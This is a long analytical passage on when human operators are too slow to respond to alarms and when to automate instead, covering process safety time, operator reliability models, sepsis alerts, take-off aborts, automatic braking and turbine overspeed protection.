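
process safety time = (reading at which the hazard occurs − reading at the alarm) / rate of change

One of their examples is a gas compressor with an alarm at 80°C and a maximum allowed temperature of 120°C. If the temperature rose by a steady 4°C a minute, an invented rate, the process safety time would be ten minutes. Real processes often speed up or slow down, so Akintoye and Harrow check each estimate with a computer simulation of the plant.

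The operator has less time than this because her action needs time to take effect before the hazard occurs. Bridges and colleagues call the period she can use the *maximum allowable response time*. It runs from the moment the reading crosses the limit to the point of no return, so it is nearly the same as available time. They usually want it to be no more than half the process safety time.

Designers partly decide how much time an operator has to respond, as the Process Safety Leadership Group shows with a worked example. A fuel tank 20 metres high fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour. If an operator needs five minutes to stop the flow after an alarm, another 100 cubic metres will enter the tank and raise the level by 20 centimetres. The designers therefore place the alarm 20 centimetres below the level at which an automatic trip would act. Placing it 40 centimetres below would give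 the operator ten minutes but leave less usable storage space.

The automatic trip in this example is allowed two minutes, which includes time for someone to close a second valve if the trip fails. Automation therefore saves three minutes compared with the operator.

### When an operator's reaction counts as protection

Industrial plants guard against serious accidents with several layers of protection, such as the normal controls, an alarm that calls for an operator's response, and an automatic shutdown. Regulators have to decide how much protection to credit to the operator's response. The basic principle of Britain's regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), is that alarm settings must leave operators enough time to carry out a defined response before conditions get worse (*Why is alarm management an issue?*).

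The usual measure of a layer's effectiveness is its *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it will not work when needed. HSE's technical guidance on control systems gives 0.1, or one failure in ten, as the figure engineers typically assume for an operator in a well-designed system. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, engineers may be able to claim 0.01, but no better. If a tank would otherwise overflow once in 20 years, an operator credited with 0.1 reduces that to once in 200 years.

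Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, last updated in 2020, an alarm and operator credited with more than a tenfold reduction in risk form a safety system that has to meet BS EN 61511. The Process Safety Leadership Group applies the same tenfold cap to automatic protection that does not meet the standard. Under these rules, such an automatic shut-off can be credited with no more risk reduction than a trained operator with enough time to respond.

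The Process Safety Leadership Group asks each site to work out how much time the operator has from its own distances, equipment and staff, and to plan for the least experienced operator as well as the veteran. It sets no minimum time, but others do, and their minimums differ widely. Akintoye and Harrow cite 20 to 30 minutes from EEMUA 191, an industry guide to alarm systems. Bridges and colleagues accept a maximum allowable response time of just over five minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room, and just over ten if someone has to go out into the plant.

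The choice of minimum response time affects which alarms count as protection. Akintoye and Harrow simulated three faults in a distillation unit, involving high temperature, high pressure and low liquid level. They concluded that an alarm could not count as effective safety protection against any of them, because each left well under 20 minutes to respond. A plant that used the five-minute minimum might have counted some of the same alarms as protection.

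An operator needs more than enough time to respond well. Bridges and colleagues give no credit to an operator for correcting a fault that she caused, because whatever led to the error, such as tiredness or a bad instruction, may still be present. In slides from 2016, HSE's Health and Safety Laboratory lists an operator with other demands on her time among the cases in which HSE would refuse credit. Few operators have only one task, so this excludes many arrangements that seem to allow enough time.

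Specialists disagree about how far to trust the operator. In Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, a former HSE inspector describes working on the principle that safety from major hazards must not depend on a human response to an alarm. Bridges and colleagues, whose consultancy advises companies on such responses, argue that many firms are prejudiced against relying on them, and that a person can recognise a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown. Both views allow a design in which the operator has the first chance to act, with an automatic shutdown as backup.

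Nuclear plant designers give operators more time to respond. In many countries they follow a convention known as the thirty-minute rule, which requires automatic systems to keep the reactor safe for about the first half hour after a fault. Operators may act during that time, but the safety analysis may not rely on them until it has passed. The exact interval varies between countries and types of fault.

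### Conventions and measurements

These figures look equally precise, but few of them came from timing people.

| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Operator fails 1 time in 10 | Convention, which HSE describes as an assumption |
| At least 20 to 30 minutes to respond | Convention in EEMUA 191 |
| 30 minutes without operator action at a nuclear plant | Convention |
| 5 or 10 minutes to decide | Convention, based partly on older estimates for nuclear control rooms |
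| 10 minutes to stop the flow into a fuel tank | One company's cautious figure, based on timed exercises |
| 2.2 to 7.0 minutes to respond to an alarm | Averages measured in drills |

Bridges and colleagues say that deciding normally takes less than a minute for the kind of alarm a site would count as protection, but their method allows five minutes in a simple plant and ten in a complex one. The ten-minute figure comes from Swain's 1983 work on nuclear control rooms, which suggested a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis within ten minutes and 99% within forty. Fixing the decision time stops analysts from choosing whatever number makes their plant pass.

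The drills come from three companies, in Malaysia, Canada and the United States. A supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm and timed the response. In 98 drills covering 12 alarms, every operator took the correct action within the time limit, which ranged from 10 to 30 minutes. The slowest average response was 7.0 minutes, for a low liquid level in a compressor drum, which had a limit of 15 minutes.

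These results suggest that trained people can respond to a familiar alarm in well under ten minutes. But the card told the operator that there was an alarm, so the drills did not test whether she would have noticed it, and they lacked the stress of a real emergency. The perfect record also does not establish a low failure rate for any single alarm. Showing with 95% confidence that people fail less than one time in ten takes 29 drills in a row without a failure, and no alarm had more than 12. Pooling all 98 drills would put the failure rate below about 3%, but only if the alarms and operators were similar enough to count as one group.

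### The human cognitive reliability curve

The chance of a response in time rises gradually as more time is available, whereas a minimum response time of 20 minutes implies that 19 minutes is useless and 20 is safe. In 1984, Hannaman and colleagues tried to describe this gradual rise with the *human cognitive reliability* model, which they based on data from nuclear power plant simulators. The model compares the time available with the median response time, within which half of all crews would respond.

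The analyst first adjusts the median for the conditions:

T½ = nominal T½ × (1 + K1)(1 + K2)(1 + K3)

K1 stands for the operators' experience, K2 for their stress and K3 for the quality of their displays and controls. Each is zero under normal conditions, positive if conditions slow people down and negative if they help. The chance that the crew has still not responded after time T is then:

P = exp(−[((T / T½) − 0.7) / 0.407]^1.2)

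The 0.7 means no crew responds in less than 0.7 times the median time. The 0.407 sets how widely response times spread, and the 1.2 sets the shape of the curve. These constants apply to *skill-based* tasks, which people perform almost automatically after training. The model has separate curves for *rule-based* tasks, where people follow a procedure, and *knowledge-based* tasks, where they have to reason about something new.

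In Hannaman's example, a reactor's automatic shutdown has failed and the crew must shut it down by hand. The nominal median is 25 seconds, 10 to detect the failure and 15 to act. The analyst sets K2 at 0.28 for a potential emergency and leaves the others at zero, which gives a median of 25 × 1.28 = 32 seconds. The crew has 79 seconds, so T / T½ is 2.47 and P comes to 0.0029, or about three failures in a thousand. The same formula shows what would happen with less time:

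| Time available | Chance of no response |
|---|---|
| 79 seconds | 0.3% |
| 60 seconds | 3% |
| 40 seconds | 24% |
| 32 seconds | 50% |

With 40 seconds available, the typical crew would finish with eight seconds to spare, yet almost one crew in four would be too late. Anyone who compares an average response time with the time available will therefore underestimate how often people fail. This supports the latency argument, but it supports an earlier alarm just as much.

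The exact probabilities are not very reliable. Humphreys's *Human Reliability Assessor's Guide* (1995) questions whether one curve can describe both failing to notice a signal and responding to it slowly, since the two processes are very different. Miscategorising a task can change the result by up to a hundredfold. The result is also very sensitive to the median. If the true median in the reactor example were 40 seconds instead of 32, the chance of failure would rise from 0.3% to about 2%. The estimate in that example starts from a figure of 25 seconds, for which it gives no evidence. Because the data came from nuclear simulators, the curve is not a sound basis for estimates about a hotline worker or a nurse.

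### Does haste make people lean on the machine more?

The curve describes only failures to respond in time, but people can also respond in time and get it wrong. The method that Bridges and colleagues use to estimate errors, adapted from one published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, multiplies the error rate by ten if the operator has only about two thirds of the time she would normally need. An operator who gets one diagnosis in a hundred wrong at her normal pace would then be estimated to get one in ten wrong. If she has more than twice the normal time, and over 20 minutes, the method cuts the error rate to between a half and a tenth of its normal value. These multipliers are working assumptions, but they give a rough estimate of how much available time affects accuracy.

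Accepting a machine's recommendation is quicker than checking it, so people in a hurry might rely on the machine more. In the experiment with 2,784 participants described earlier, people corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when corrections took more effort. This supports the idea only indirectly, because the experiment varied effort and not time. Haste could also make people rely on the machine less, if reading its advice would take too long and they fall back on a practised routine instead.

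Relying more on the model is not always harmful. A rushed reviewer who accepts everything corrects none of the model's errors and spoils none of its right answers, so both *c* and *s* are zero and accuracy is the same as the model's own. If a deadline leaves her time to press "approve" but not to check anything, her review delays the decision without making it more accurate. The same deadline may do less harm to someone who has practised a single response to a single clear signal, because that person has little to work out.

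### From five seconds to three hours

How fast people can respond depends mostly on how much of the work they have done beforehand. Airline pilots get only about five seconds to begin obeying a collision warning, but they are trained, are already at the controls, and have a system that has diagnosed the problem. A driver who takes over from an automated car may have to look up from something else and work out what is happening on the road. The United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping normally gives the driver at least ten seconds before the car begins to bring itself to a stop. Both figures are design allowances, not measurements of how fast people respond.

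Response times in hospitals are much longer. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which early treatment matters. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) continuously scans patients' records, including vital signs and laboratory results, and alerts clinicians to possible cases. A clinician evaluates the patient and confirms or dismisses the alert. According to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*, clinicians evaluated almost 90% of the alerts, more than half of them within an hour. The researchers said staff typically respond to only 6 to 45% of alerts from other systems.

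Roy Adams and colleagues studied whether patients did better when clinicians responded quickly to TREWS alerts. Medical Xpress (2022) reports that TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals during the study. The researchers analysed 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics, comparing those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours with those whose alert nobody confirmed in that time. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert was confirmed within three hours (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%. Among patients whom the system also flagged as high risk, the difference was 4.5 points (0.8 to 8.3).

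We can't read this as the number of lives that a faster response saves, because nobody assigned patients to a quick or a slow response at random. Clinicians may confirm an alert sooner when the symptoms are typical, and such patients may also be easier to treat. A well-staffed ward may both answer alerts quickly and give better care generally. Either would make speed look more valuable than it is. The result could also understate the value of speed, since clinicians may hurry to the sickest patients, who are more likely to die however fast the response. Adams and colleagues could adjust for differences that appeared in the records, but not for unrecorded ones, such as how busy the nurses were.

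The comparison also does not show how much TREWS helped, because TREWS monitored both groups. A trial that switched the alerts on in randomly chosen wards would measure this without requiring anyone to delay treatment on purpose.

The first hour may be the most useful figure for choosing between human and machine. Examining a patient and confirming an alert probably takes minutes, so much of the delay is likely the time before a clinician sees the alert or can reach the bedside. A hospital could shorten that time by sending the alert to whoever is free, and a clinician would still decide on the treatment.

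## When does slowness justify full automation?

A plant may shorten every part of an operator's response and still find that she can't stop a failing pump in time. The latency argument then looks hard to resist. Written out in full, it runs:

1. Harm will follow unless someone or something acts within the available time.
2. A person cannot complete a response within that time.
3. A machine can.
4. Therefore the machine should act without waiting for a person.

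Inagaki describes two modes of the US Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships against attack. In one, the system handles weapon delivery but an operator has to press the fire button. In the other, the system defends the ship with no operator involved, because an operator may not be able to complete the necessary actions in the short time available.

All three premises could be true and the conclusion still false, because none of them concerns how often the machine is right. If the alarm is false, a machine that reacts in a tenth of a second only makes the mistake sooner. *An assigned responsibility system for robotic teleoperation control* describes an experiment in which a robot had to close valves. The robot took an average of 104.7 seconds when fully automatic and 174 seconds when it had to wait for an operator to choose its route, but the fully automatic version failed to reach its goal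 more often. The argument therefore needs the further premise that letting the machine act would do less expected harm than leaving the decision to a person, even after counting the harm from the person's late responses.

The four steps support only removing the human as an approver ("in the loop"). A person who can't approve an action in time may still be able to reverse it, so a plant would need a further reason to remove her as a supervisor ("on the loop") as well.

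### The expected-value test

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a way to check the missing premise. Their test compares a person and a machine on the expected value of their decisions, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. It needs the rates at which each of them misses faults and raises false alarms, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the probability of a fault in the first place. If we count only the costs of errors, a comparison of this kind reduces to working out the following for each candidate:

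expected cost = P(fault) × P(miss) × cost of a miss + P(no fault) × P(false alarm) × cost of a false alarm

In this invented example, a missed fault costs $500,000 and a false alarm costs $20,000. A person misses 10% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of the checks where nothing is wrong. A machine misses 1% of faults but raises a false alarm in 5% of such checks. At a plant where one check in 1,000 involves a fault, the person's errors cost an average of about $250 a check and the machine's about $1,000. At a plant where one check in 20 involves a fault, the person's errors cost about $2,700 a check and the machine's about $1,200. The machine is the better choice at the second plant because faults are more common there, even though both error rates are the same as at the first.

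A correct decision that comes too late does the same damage as a miss. Time is not a direct input to the calculation, but the calculation can account for it by including the chance that a person responds before the deadline.

### The pump with a deadline

Take a pump whose alarm has just sounded. The plant can connect the alarm to an automatic stop, or it can let an operator decide whether to stop the pump. The comparison needs six quantities:

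- *q*, the share of alarms that are real;
- *F*, the cost of stopping the pump;
- *L*, the loss if the pump fails;
- *s*, the share of false alarms that the operator correctly rejects;
- *m*, the share of real alarms that she wrongly rejects;
- *r*, the chance that she responds in time.

If the automatic stop always works, it costs *F* per alarm, whether the alarm is real or false. With the operator deciding, a real fault ends in a timely stop with probability *a* = *r*(1 − *m*), since she has to be both right and quick. The expected cost per alarm is then:

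cost with operator = q[aF + (1 − a)L] + (1 − q)(1 − s)F

The first part covers real alarms, which cost *F* if she stops the pump in time and *L* if she doesn't. The second covers false alarms that she fails to reject, each of which leads to a needless stop.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of alarms are real, a stop costs $20,000 and a failure costs $500,000. The operator rejects 90% of false alarms and wrongly rejects 5% of real ones. Automatic stopping costs $20,000 per alarm. The operator's decisions cost $10,400 per alarm if she always responds in time, but $56,000 if she does so in only half of cases. The two arrangements cost the same when *r*, the probability that she responds in time, is about 0.89.

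Rearranging the formula shows what is being traded. The operator is the better choice when:

(1 − q)sF > q(1 − a)(L − F)

The left side is what she saves by refusing needless stops, here $14,400 per alarm. The right side is the extra loss from real faults that she rejects or reaches too late, which is $4,800 if she always responds in time and $50,400 if she does so half the time.

Managers who trust their operator's judgement may therefore still want an automatic stop if she is late more than about one time in nine. But this break-even point depends heavily on the quality of the alarm, as the next table shows. Only *q* changes between the rows.

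| Share of alarms that are real | The operator is cheaper if she responds in time at least |
|---|---|
| 5% | 30% of the time |
| 10% | 70% of the time |
| 20% | 89% of the time |
| 30% | 96% of the time |
| 50% | Never cheaper, however fast she is |

If most alarms are false, a slow operator does better than a machine that responds instantly, because she mostly prevents pointless stops. The plant should automate when half the alarms are real, even if the operator has unlimited time to decide, because her occasional rejection of a real alarm does more harm than all the needless stops she prevents.

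A deadline too short for any operator to meet is the clearest test of the missing premise. The plant can then either stop the pump at every alarm, which costs $20,000 each time, or ignore the alarms, which costs an average of *qL* per alarm. Ignoring them is cheaper if fewer than 4% are real (*F*/*L* = 20,000/500,000). So even where people are certain to be too slow, an alarm that is false often enough should not control the pump.

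Such alarms are easy to build because serious faults are rare. Suppose a fault is present in one check in 1,000, and a model flags 95% of faults and only 1% of healthy readings. In 10,000 checks it would flag an average of 9.5 real faults and about 100 healthy readings, so only about 9% of its alarms would be real. A supplier could truthfully call this model 99% accurate. Anyone who wants to automate a decision for speed should first ask for *q*. Plants can estimate it from their own alarm records if those records show which alarms were real.

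### What the calculation leaves out

The automatic stop won't always work. Inagaki points out that hardware, software and bad data can cause a computer to fail, and that operators may then have to watch it closely on top of their other work. If the stop failed on one alarm in ten, its cost would rise from $20,000 to $28,000 per alarm, and the operator would be cheaper as long as she responded in time to at least 81% of alarms.

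The formula also treats the operator's speed and her judgement as separate. If she can meet the deadline only by rushing, *s* may fall and *m* may rise as *r* improves. A plant that measures her judgement in unhurried conditions and her speed in drills with an obvious fault will overestimate how well she does when she has to use both at once.

Expected value may also be the wrong standard. It treats one loss of $500,000 as equivalent to 25 needless stops, but a small firm that could not survive the loss would reasonably pay extra to avoid it. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss other criteria. Where a failure could kill someone, the plant also has to decide how to weigh a death against lost production, however fast the machine is.

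### The rejected take-off

The pump example uses the same arrangement for every alarm. In *Design of Human-Machine Interactions for Enhancing Comfort and Safety*, Inagaki (2005) analyses a decision for which the best arrangement changes within seconds.

When an alert indicates an engine failure during the take-off run, the standard rule is to abort if the aircraft is below a speed called V1. At or above V1, the crew continue the take-off and then make an emergency landing, because trying to stop could take the aircraft off the end of the runway. The rule is simple, but pilots have only one or two seconds to recognise the alert, work out what has happened, decide, and begin to slow down. A burst tyre or a bird strike can look much like an engine failure.

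In Inagaki's model, the alert may be false, and the pilot may believe it, disbelieve it, or hesitate because he can't tell. A hesitating pilot's policy is either to trust the alert and treat the engine as failed, or to distrust it and treat the engine as working. The possible mistakes are an unnecessary abort, a lift-off that should not have happened, and an abort above V1 that ends in an overrun. Inagaki compares the expected loss once an alert has sounded if a pilot decides with the expected loss if an automated system decides.

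| When the alert sounds | Who could begin an abort before V1 | Whose decision has the lower expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Far below V1 | Both | Pilot |
| Shortly before V1 | The automation, and a pilot who doesn't hesitate | Depends on the situation |
| Almost at V1 | Only the automation | Depends on the situation |
| So close to V1 that nobody can act before it | Neither | Automation |

(In the first and last rows the losses can also be equal.)

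Far below V1, the pilot should decide even though he may be slow or mistaken. There is time to absorb a delay, and he has some chance of recognising a false alert.

The third row matches the latency argument exactly. An abort would have to begin before V1, and the automation can begin one in time but no pilot can. Yet automation is not always better in the model, because a system that aborts at once will also abort for false alerts, while a pilot who is too late to abort can still take off. Whether automation is better presumably depends on how often alerts are false and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

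In the fourth row, the automation should decide, although its speed doesn't help because neither it nor the pilot can begin an abort before V1. Its advantage is that it continues the takeoff, which is the right action, without hesitating. An "engine failure" alert means "abort" before V1 and "continue" after it, and a pilot may choose the wrong one. This is also why a hesitating pilot does at least as well by distrusting the alert, because he continues if he treats the engine as working.

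If the danger comes from misreading a message, one solution is to change the message. Inagaki shows that in the fourth situation, displaying "Go" or "Abort" would in theory reduce the pilot's expected loss to that of the automation. Inagaki, Takae and Moray then tested this in a flight simulator. The new messages helped pilots decide correctly, but some aircraft still overran the runway when pilots had full authority. None did when the computer could take over and continue the take-off. Inagaki's summary gives no counts, so the size of the difference is unclear, but the result suggests that a better display may not remove all the errors people make in one or two seconds.

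The model supports giving the machine authority to decide during a small part of the take-off run, but not throughout it. It also does not support the principle, common in aviation, that the human must always have final authority.

### Warning a driver or braking for her

Drivers have less time to act than most machine operators, and less training. According to Inagaki, a collision warning in a car may come only a few seconds before the crash. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) compares a car that warns its driver with one that brakes for her.

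The car ahead brakes hard, and the driver does nothing. To help, the computer has to recognise the danger (with probability *d*) and notice that she isn't braking (with probability *n*). A warning also requires her to respond effectively (with probability *w*). The chances of avoiding the accident are:

with a warning = d × n × w

with automatic braking = d × n

Automatic braking can't do worse than a warning here, because a warning also depends on the driver's response, which can only lower the share of accidents prevented. With invented values of 0.95, 0.99 and, for the driver's response, 0.7, a warning would prevent 66% of these accidents and automatic braking 94%.

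But the computer may also detect a danger that isn't there. This happens equally often whether it warns the driver or brakes automatically, but the consequences differ. A needless warning irritates the driver and makes her less likely to believe the next one, while needless emergency braking on a clear road may cause the car behind to crash into her. Evidence that automatic braking prevents more of the accidents it is meant to prevent therefore doesn't show that it makes driving safer overall. That also depends on how often the car brakes needlessly and how often such braking causes a crash.

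A car can also combine warning and braking. Inagaki reports a computer simulation, done with Furukawa, of a car that controls its own distance from the vehicle ahead but can't handle a sudden stop with ordinary braking. One version only warned the driver, another warned her and then braked if she hadn't responded within a set time, and a third warned and braked at the same time. The warning alone led to significantly more accidents than either form of automatic braking, especially when a long uneventful drive had made the simulated driver less attentive. So a machine may be able to give the person the first chance to act and still prevent accidents that a warning alone would not. How far this applies to real roads depends on how realistic the simulated drivers were.

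An experiment with real people found errors similar to the omission errors in Skitka's study. Twenty students drove with a similar cruise control, first without any alert when the car ahead braked hard, then for seven trials with a correct alert each time. In the next trial, the alert failed to sound when the car ahead braked hard, and the students were significantly late to respond.

The pump calculation does not include such errors because it starts when an alarm sounds. They can happen even if the operator makes every decision, and may be worse if an automatic stop leaves her with nothing to do.

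### Whether people accept a machine that overrules them

An automatic system saves no time if staff switch it off. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, asked participants to rate their trust in automation that could take over decisions when time was short. Trust fell when the automation made a mistake, and also when it was correct but the participant disagreed with it.

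The researchers looked separately at cases in which the automation took a safety action and allowed nobody to intervene. Participants continued to trust the automation if it was completely reliable, but tended to trust it less if it was highly reliable and occasionally wrong. People who give a machine a low trust rating won't necessarily disconnect it, and participants in an experiment don't have to live with the consequences. Still, the result suggests that trust could be a problem for the pump, where four in five automatic stops would be for false alarms. The plant's managers might accept these stops in order to avoid failures, while the operators who have to restart the pump each time might see only a machine that is usually wrong. Itoh and colleagues conclude that people are more likely to accept such systems if they understand the situation in which the machine is acting.

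### Sensing earlier

The latency argument's second premise, that a person can't respond in time, may no longer hold if the plant detects the fault earlier, for instance with a lower alarm threshold.

A lower threshold also brings more false alarms, because early evidence is usually weaker. Inagaki and Sheridan describe this trade-off for cars, where a computer that waits as long as possible before assessing the situation makes fewer mistakes but leaves the driver less time to respond. An earlier alarm therefore tends to raise *r* and lower *q*.

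Whether lowering the alarm threshold is worthwhile depends on how many more faults the operator can respond to in time and how many more false alarms she gets. Suppose 20% of alarms are now real, but they come so late that she responds in time to only half of the real faults. A lower threshold would let her respond in time to 95% of real faults, but only 10% of alarms would be real. The plant would then get ten alarms for each real fault instead of five, so it has to compare costs per real fault, not per alarm.

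| Arrangement | Cost per real fault |
|---|---|
| Late alarm, operator decides | $280,000 |
| Late alarm, automatic stop | $100,000 |
| Early alarm, automatic stop | $200,000 |
| Early alarm, operator decides | $84,800 |

The early alarm doubles the cost of automatic stopping and makes the operator the cheapest choice. This fits the analysis in *Systems with Human Monitors*, which treats an automatic monitor and the person who checks its alarms as one detection system. The alarm setting that best balances detections and false alarms for the monitor alone is not the best setting for the two together. A plant that compares a person with a machine at the same alarm setting may therefore be testing one of them under the wrong conditions.

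But the operator's advantage in the table is small, and it disappears if her chance of responding in time falls below about 92%. It could easily fall that far if she gets twice as many alarms and nine in ten of them are false. *From Sensing to Sense-Making*, a paper on wearable sensors, says that people may ignore or silence frequent and unspecific healthcare alarms even when the alarms are technically correct. Earlier sensing is a much stronger reply to the latency argument when it comes from a better sensor, which can give more warning without more false alarms.

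There are also limits to how early a signal can come. Some faults occur with almost no warning. In financial trading and other settings where a faster rival sets the deadline, a better sensor may give the rival the same head start.

### Shortening the approval chain

If an operator has to wait for a supervisor, the plant can let her act alone. If that raised her chance of responding in time from 50% to 95%, and the other figures kept their original values, the cost of her decisions would fall from $56,000 to about $15,000 per alarm, below the $20,000 cost of an automatic stop.

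The supervisor may have been catching some false alarms, so the operator might reject fewer of them by herself. In this example she could let many more through and still be the better choice because of the time saved, as long as she rejected at least 59% of false alarms.

Removing an approval step can help even when a machine does most of the work. Inagaki describes a simulation by Furukawa, Niwa and himself in which operators and automation carried out an emergency procedure for a burst steam generator tube at a nuclear power plant. The researchers compared systems that waited for the operator's approval, went ahead unless she vetoed the action, or acted first and then informed her. The veto system had the shortest expected time to finish the procedure. Surprisingly, it beat automatic execution, which doesn't wait for anyone. Perhaps automation sometimes made errors that took time to correct,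 and a veto could stop them first. Automatic execution was slower than the veto system but gave the operator the lowest mental workload. These results come from a simulation of a single procedure, and they can't show how often a real operator would use her veto well.

Shortening the chain only removes delays that the organisation has created. It can't help an operator who needs more time than is available just to understand the alarm.

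### Automating only the urgent step

The last reply is that even when a machine must do something immediately, it may not have to do everything. For example, after the Cali crash, Inagaki suggested that the speed brakes should retract automatically. This would have helped carry out a climb that the pilots themselves had already decided to make.

This step is safe to automate because false alarms should be very rare. Inagaki finds it hard to imagine a situation in which a pilot would want maximum thrust and the speed brakes at the same time. If the machine detects both, one of them is almost certainly a mistake, and the thrust shows what the pilot now wants. In the pump formula, *q* is close to one and *F* is close to zero, so human judgement could save hardly anything.

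Most urgent steps are harder to separate from the decision. Stopping the pump is both the urgent step and the expensive one, so automating the stop would automate the whole decision. To leave that decision to the operator, the plant would need a cheaper action that delays the damage, such as running the pump more slowly while the operator investigates. If no such action exists, and neither a better sensor nor a shorter chain of approval would let the operator decide in time, the choice again depends on the expected-value test.

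## Is predictive maintenance too fast for people?

Predictive maintenance forecasts wear over days, weeks or months, while machinery protection uses a protective trip to stop a machine within seconds or less. The usual example of a decision too fast for people, a factory machine that breaks before anyone reads the alert, conflates the two. The same bearing may have both systems, one forecasting that it will need replacing next month and the other shutting the machine down if the shaft starts to shake violently tonight.

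Emerson's *Rotating Machinery Protection and API Standard 670*, a blog post from an equipment supplier, advises choosing between protection and prediction by how long the machine typically takes to fail. A machine that fails violently within milliseconds needs protection, while monitoring and prediction may be the better choice for one that takes hours, days or months. Anyone who uses maintenance to argue that people are too slow therefore has to specify whether they mean protection or prediction.

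### From detectable fault to failure

A forecast is useful only if a fault can be detected some time before it stops the machine. Maintenance engineers use P (potential failure) for the moment when a fault becomes detectable and F (functional failure) for the moment when the machine can no longer do its job. The time between them is the P–F interval.

The interval depends on the sensor as well as the fault. US railways mostly use trackside heat detectors to find failing wheel bearings. A newer type picks up the noise that a flaw makes, but only a few locations have it, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Accident Investigation Summary Report* (2024) on a derailment in Ohio. Heat is a late sign, and Fortune (2024) reports that it can take a while to travel from a burning bearing to the outside of the axle, where a detector can measure it.

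How often someone takes a measurement also matters, because a fault may become detectable just after the last check:

shortest warning = P–F interval − time between measurements

Suppose a motor bearing has a P–F interval of 60 days and a technician measures its vibration every 30 days. The plant can count on only 30 days' warning. If a new bearing takes 21 days to arrive, that leaves nine days for everything else. A permanent sensor that measures every minute would give nearly 60 days' warning. A manager who then spent a day deciding whether to replace the bearing would use less than 2% of that time.

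Some intervals are shorter. The study of petrochemical pumps in Qatar described earlier aimed to predict abnormal behaviour only minutes ahead. The railway bearing in Ohio failed completely a little over an hour after its temperature had been too low to trigger any alert. A forecast can therefore be fairly urgent, but even an hour is much longer than the few minutes that trained operators took to respond to alarms in drills.

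Some models also estimate a part's *remaining useful life*, the time or operating hours left before it fails. The estimate should come with a range. If a model predicts that a bearing will last 40 days on average but has a 10% chance of failing within 15, a repair that takes 21 days to arrange will come too late in more than one case in ten. Planning around the 40-day average repeats the mistake of comparing an operator's average response time with a deadline. Replacing every part at the first sign of wear avoids that mistake but wastes working life and stops the machine more often than necessary. Weighing the risk of failure against the drawbacks of early replacement requires knowledge of costs and production schedules, and people normally have time to do it.

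### How a protective trip works

A steam turbine can destroy itself much faster than this. The steam turns a shaft that drives a generator, a compressor or a pump. If the coupling to that machine breaks, the shaft loses almost all its load while the steam keeps turning it, so it speeds up. If it spins too fast, the turbine can throw off its blades and release high-pressure steam.

Taylor and Smith, two engineers who work on turbine controls, explained the protection against this in a 2009 tutorial. In the traditional design, a spring holds a small weight, or bolt, inside the spinning shaft. When the shaft goes too fast, the weight moves outwards against the spring and strikes a lever. The lever opens a valve that drains oil from a pipe. The pressure of that oil holds the steam valve open, so draining it shuts the steam valve. The device contains no software or learned model.

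Newer turbines have sensors that count the passing teeth of a wheel on the shaft. A processor converts the count into a speed and compares it with the limit. If the speed is too high, the processor cuts the current to a solenoid valve, an electrically operated valve that drains the oil. The rest of the sequence is the same as before.

The American Petroleum Institute (API), an industry body, sets requirements for such equipment in its standard API 670, *Machinery Protection Systems*. The 2014 edition, which API reaffirmed in 2022, covers vibration monitoring and emergency shutdown as well as overspeed. The 2000 edition, which Taylor and Smith quote, normally allows an overspeed system 40 milliseconds to detect the excess speed and switch its output. Turbomachinery Magazine describes the requirement as 40 milliseconds or faster, depending on how quickly the turbine accelerates.

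Even 40 milliseconds leaves little time to measure the speed. Taylor and Smith estimate that the output relay uses about 10 of them, leaving 30. If the shaft passes the limit just after one measurement has started, the system won't detect this until the next one ends. Each measurement can therefore take at most 15 milliseconds, the time of one turn at 4,000 revolutions a minute.

The 40-millisecond limit also covers only the first part of the response. The figures below come from different systems that Taylor and Smith discuss.

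| Step | Time taken |
|---|---|
| Measure speed, compare it with the limit and switch the output | Up to 40 milliseconds |
| Solenoid valve begins to release oil | 9 milliseconds for a fast valve, about 140 for a slower one |
| Oil drains away | About 30 milliseconds through a short pipe, 100 through a long one |
| Steam valve closes | Hundreds of milliseconds |

While all this happens, the turbine keeps accelerating. If we treat the acceleration as constant, then:

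speed gained = acceleration × total delay

Suppose a turbine trips at 4,000 revolutions a minute and gains 500 every second, an invented rate. With the slower solenoid valve, the long pipe and a steam valve that closes in 300 milliseconds, the total delay is 580 milliseconds, during which the turbine gains 290 revolutions a minute, or about 7%. If an operator first had to press a button and took five seconds, the turbine would gain another 2,500 and end up about 70% above the trip speed. Better training could not make up that difference. Digital Refining notes that small and medium turbines are especially hard to protect because their light rotors speed up quickly, and both API 670 and Operations Engineer's *Preventing overspeeds* warn that 40 milliseconds is sometimes too slow.

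### Voting between sensors

A fast response alone would not make the trip's decisions good. As the pump calculation showed, the value of an automatic stop depends on the share of its alarms that are real. That share is high for a trip partly because it measures the danger itself, excess speed, whereas a model that forecasts wear has to infer a hidden fault from indirect signs. The trip's false alarms come mainly from faulty sensors, for which designers have a simple remedy.

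They fit three sensors with separate circuits and stop the turbine only if at least two of them detect overspeed. Engineers call this two-out-of-three voting. If each sensor independently has a chance *p* of giving a false reading when a decision is due, the chance of a needless stop is:

3p²(1 − p) + p³

The first term covers exactly two false readings, and the second covers three. The same formula gives the chance of a missed overspeed if *p* is the chance that a sensor fails to detect one. The table uses an invented value of 1% for both kinds of error.

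| Rule for stopping | Needless stop | Missed overspeed |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor, acting alone | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of three sensors | 3% | 0.0001% |
| Any two of three sensors | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| All three sensors | 0.0001% | 3% |

Two-out-of-three voting reduces both false alarms and misses, which a higher alarm threshold does not, and it avoids the delay of asking a person to check.

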